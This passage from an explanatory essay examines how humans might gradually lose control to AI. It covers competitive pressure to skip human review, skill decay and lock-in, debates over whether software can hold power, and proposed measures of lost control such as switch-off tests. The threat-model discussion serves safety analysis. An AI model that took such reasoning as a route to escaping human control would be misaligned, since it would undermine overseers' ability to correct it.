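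The main historical evidence offered for such a loss of control comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Such a government needs its citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Political scientists dispute how strong this effect is. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, and Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Even the richest oil state still needs human police and soldiers, so we can't learn from them what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

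AI might remove that need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people in nearly all mental work, which would leave workers with nowhere to move. This is a forecast, but the military cases contain small examples. Maven let an American corps work with a far smaller targeting team, and Lavender let Israeli commanders do without many of the analysts they would otherwise have needed, which left fewer people in a position to refuse.

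Firms that hold back from delegating decisions to AI then lose ground to competitors, and this can happen without any firm changing its policy. Suppose firms that review every AI decision grow by 3% a year, while firms that skip the review start with a tenth of the market and grow by 8% a year. The second group will have half the market after about 46 years. If skipping the review lets them grow by 30% a year, they will reach half in about nine years.

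*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible stage before full replacement, in which people who work with AI outcompete people who work without it. If the AI shifts a team's output away from what its human members value, the economy drifts from human values while humans still have jobs.

The last part of the argument is that the economy, the state and culture weaken one another. People normally use one of them to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this can backfire. If AI takes most jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the shortage of money, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and opinions, as tobacco firms did for decades.

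| Step in the argument | Evidence so far | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | History of taxes and armies; disputed findings on oil states | How a state behaves when it needs almost nobody |
| AI removes the need | Particular jobs in armies and banks | The replacement of most human work |
| Competition punishes those who hold back | When Google left Project Maven, Palantir took its place | That regulation cannot stop this |
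| Economy, state and culture weaken one another | Lobbying and propaganda before AI | That AI will do this to all three at once |
| People cannot recover control | None | All of it |

### How an office forgets its old job

The last row of the table needs separate evidence because people often delegate things and take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It therefore separates how much influence people have today from how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. Loan officers at the Chinese lender had almost no influence for a time, but the company could restore it and did. Conversely, people in a society could have plenty of influence now but poor prospects of keeping it.

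*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a temporary arrangement might become permanent. In its account, institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. Their staff lose the ability to judge the results and eventually can't contest them. The paper asserts these steps but doesn't measure any of them.

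There is some evidence that skills decay when people rely on automation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with much of the automation off. The pilots still flew well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. This is a concern for reviewers because their job is mostly to keep track of what is happening.

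An institution can also lose a skill even if nobody there gets worse at it. Suppose an office has 100 people who each process 100 cases a month by hand. It installs software, stops teaching newcomers the old method, and each year loses 15% of the people who still know it.

| Years after the software arrives | People who know the old method | Cases they could process each month, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
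| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 61 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,000 |

On the first day, the office can switch the software off and lose only its benefits, but doing so ten years later would leave 8,000 people a month waiting for a decision until the office had trained new staff. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills may begin to decline before any software arrives, because students and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to replace it.

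The workload may grow too, as it did when SAVE started checking voters in bulk. An agency that promises bulk checks cannot go back to the old method, no matter how many people remember how to use it.

A minister may then keep a bad system for sensible reasons. If a system does €1 million of harm a year and would cost €3 million to switch off, a minister who expects to leave in two years will see only €2 million of harm before she goes, which is less than the cost of switching it off. Her successor faces the same calculation with a higher switching cost. After ten years the harm has reached €10 million, though nobody decided to give up control.

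Economists call this lock-in, meaning that a past choice has become too costly to reverse even if a better one exists. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges. The Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge prevail over more than twenty others. But lock-in is not always permanent. In 1886, after long preparation, railways in the American South used thousands of skilled workers to move the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track to a new gauge in about two days. The office in the table could likewise rebuild its staff, as long as somebody can still teach the method and somebody has the authority and money to order the rebuilding.

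### Slow adoption and better brakes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Electricity didn't clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. In August 2024, more than two years ago, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

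They have little faith in requiring a human to approve every action. Like Ben Green, they think this person usually becomes a rubber stamp, and they add that a rival that skips human approval may win. They would rely on regular audits, tight limits on what a system can access, designs that let people undo what the software has done, and automatic stops, such as the circuit breakers that followed the flash crash of 2010. They also expect markets to help, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks.

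This is a good description of trading, where systems can be stopped and losses show up at once. But it depends on harm being easy to trace to a product, as a car crash is. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because researchers still can't agree what harm the feeds did, and neither customers nor regulators acted quickly. A gradual loss of influence would be at least as hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which can be adopted quickly. About two weeks into a war, the Israeli army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining them.

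Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the limit. That prediction already looks doubtful. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI out-persuaded elite debaters and raised more for charity than professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that people often give to charity willingly, so the donations do not refute their prediction, but the results do suggest that the limit is further off than they thought.

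Slow adoption also doesn't refute a theory that humans lose control slowly. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can take a long time and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Slow adoption does give people time to notice the loss. In the example of the competing firms, regulators would have nine years or 46 depending on how much a firm gains by skipping human review, and nobody has measured that gain across an economy. Regulators could also reduce the gain. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American meatpackers and steamboat owners also competed by neglecting safety until the law made them pay for the harm. If liability costs cut the careless firms' growth below 3%, the careful ones would gain on them.

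Kulveit and colleagues reply that such rules work only if most countries adopt them, and that the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička objects that theories of gradual disempowerment include every feedback that speeds the loss of human control but leave out those that slow it, such as popular resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 Hollywood writers struck partly over AI and demanded rules on its use. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions. He admits that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading.

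Resistance succeeds when the people who resist are hard to replace. California's counties could resist the White House because they held the ballots, but the Pentagon replaced Google after its employees protested. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will make almost everyone easy to replace, including soldiers. Many revolutions have succeeded because troops refused to fire, and a government with automated police and weapons would not face that risk.

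### Whether software can hold power at all

Some people reject the question. They argue that software cannot hold power because it has no desires, so any power a loan officer or general loses must pass to the software's owner.

A credit score has no power under two well-known definitions, because it has no will and intends nothing. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's own will even against resistance, and Bertrand Russell defined it as the production of intended effects. Other definitions depend only on effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe power as the ability to modify one's environment, which software plainly has, as do natural forces such as rivers.

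*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports a more useful classification, which Bales proposed in 2024. AI could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making them less able to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only domination seems to require something like an intention, so people could lose control in the other two ways to software that has no intentions.

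Owners do not always gain the power that others lose, so the second half of the objection is false as a general rule. Knight Capital owned its router and was nearly ruined when the router made trades that nobody at the firm intended. By Weber's definition, no one had power over those trades. An owner gains power only if his intentions still determine what the software does, as when a bank's risk committee changes a threshold.

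Definitions based on effects have the opposite weakness, because Knight's router would count as powerful when it was merely out of control. A more sensible definition would be that software holds power if it keeps steering events in one direction despite people's attempts to change that direction. No software in these cases meets that definition. The simulated traders that learned to hold back come closest, because they respond to a rival that breaks the pattern, but their owners could still have switched them off.

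Software can have authority without power in this sense. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) notes that people may treat a machine's output as authoritative because an organisation's rules require it, even though the machine doesn't understand its role. A Texas clerk who removes a voter from the rolls because of a match on her screen is obeying state law, and the match has authority only because the legislature gave it some.

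### Weber's ministers

In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, Weber described something like Harari's prime minister, a political leader who faces his trained officials as an amateur faces experts. The officials know the files and keep much of what they know secret. After dominating German government for decades, Bismarck left office in 1890 and found that the officials he had appointed carried on as if someone had replaced a single part in a machine. Weber also thought it was almost impossible to do without a well-run bureaucracy, and noted that it will work for whoever controls it, including a foreign conqueror.

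Dependence on experts is old, and societies have found ways to live with it. Weber wanted parliament to have the right to question officials and inspect their files. Some of these remedies work less well on software.

| What a minister may want to do | If the expert is an official | If the expert is software |
|---|---|---|
| Question the advice | He can give his reasons, or lie | Staff can rerun the case with one fact changed, but an explanation in words may not match the real cause |
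| Dismiss the expert | A deputy takes over | Deleting a program is easy, but replacing it may take months and another vendor |
| Punish bad advice | He fears for his career | Only the vendor or the operator has anything to fear |
| Avoid a challenge to her orders | He may object, leak or resign | It refuses only what its design and training lead it to refuse |

Software has some advantages over human officials. Testers can give it the same case a thousand times and change one detail each time, which they can't do with an official. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that AI, if its owners control it, takes no bribes, builds no rival power base and does not oppose a leader out of personal conviction. A minister who feels that her officials run the ministry might find this very attractive.

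Citizens have more reason than ministers to worry about replacing officials with software, because an official's conscience sometimes protects citizens from a minister. Missouri clerks, for example, complained about SAVE's errors, which software that removed voters automatically would not have done. Replacing officials may therefore solve Weber's problem for ministers but leave the public with less protection from them.

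Park argues that renting an adviser from a vendor also separates accountability from control. The minister must answer to parliament for a decision, but the vendor whose training shaped the advice does not.

### If a few people end up in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to gain power than about AI escaping control. They expect AI to amplify problems that societies already have, such as inequality, surveillance and attacks on democracy. The failure-mode paper leaves open how influence is divided among people. If a hundred executives and officials ran the world with obedient AI, humanity as a whole would, on one reading, still have some control, even though almost everyone would have lost theirs.

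Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this danger but doubt that even the owners would be safe. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Competition would also limit the owners, because an executive who insists on understanding every decision may lose her market to one who doesn't. A few people could therefore gain power first and lose it to the process later, though no case so far has reached that later stage.

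Jedlička thinks that many ordinary people could end up supporting such a system. Employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI would want it to keep growing, and might defend it against the people it had put out of work.

The proposed remedies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread AI widely, because limiting it to a few licensed companies would give those companies more power. Someone who fears uncontrollable AI may want those limits. Kulveit and colleagues would restrict some uses of AI, but they also warn that a state strong enough to protect people from AI gains power over them.

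### Good decisions that nobody understands

The philosopher John Danaher thinks delegation can do harm even when it works. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how far people can understand them or take part. He does not mean that computers seize the government. He distinguishes this opacity from the complaint that companies and states collect personal data in secret. A court that can forbid secret collection still cannot make a judge or a citizen understand a method too complex for any human.

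Danaher's argument borrows from David Estlund, who asked why the wisest people should not rule. It assumes that some political outcomes are better than others and that some people are better at achieving them. If a government's legitimacy, its right to impose its decisions, depends on good outcomes, then those people should have the authority. Danaher replaces the wise with algorithms. A tax office might catch more cheats with software that picks whom to audit for reasons no inspector can follow, and if only results matter, the office should use it.

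Danaher resists that conclusion because he thinks that legitimacy also depends on the procedure, and that people should be able to understand and influence decisions that bind them. He considers two responses and is pessimistic about both. People could refuse such systems and give up their benefits, or adapt by finding some way to keep up with them.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity is not wrong in itself, but makes a human government illegitimate when it leads officials to violate duties they owe the public, such as a duty to give reasons. Algorithms seem to have no such duties, so the paper concludes that we cannot simply apply the standards for human governments to them.

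The reply is right about algorithms, but a tax office still has duties after it buys one. The EU's highest court took this approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case, when it refused to accept complexity as an excuse. Danaher's threat is greatest where nobody has to answer for the result, or where the organisation that must answer truly doesn't know. The threat also helps explain why people might not resist a gradual loss of control. If the software keeps making good decisions, people who want to understand them will seem to be holding everybody back.

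### What would show that control is slipping

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up authority. It suggests following the same institutions over time. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital, the share of large corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws.

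Most of these figures measure delegation but not whether people can still take back control. Stock exchanges have delegated nearly everything to software and can still stop it within seconds. A better test is to switch a system off for a day. An office could then record how many cases its staff complete, how many they get wrong, and how long they take to catch up. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and others that used a similar method. Pairs of people steered robotic vehicles remotely with automatic help, which the researchers then turned off. They found changes in how readily people gave way to one another, which they would have missed had they looked only at how well the vehicles drove.

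Suppose an office repeats its test every year, and the time it needs to catch up rises from two days to three weeks and then to six months. If the software became faster and more accurate over the same years, every ordinary performance report would look excellent. The office should also count the people who can do the work unaided and find out how long changing vendors would take.

To tell whether people are losing control across a whole country, researchers would have to measure whether elections, strikes and lawsuits still change what institutions do. They would need a baseline from before AI spread, which may be low. Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. Once they accounted for what rich Americans and organised interest groups wanted, the views of average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy. Critics reply that average and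 rich Americans usually want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page are right, though, a similar result in 2040 would not show that AI had reduced average citizens' influence.

Such studies also need records of which decisions software influenced, which US Central Command apparently lacked for its 2024 air strikes in Iraq.
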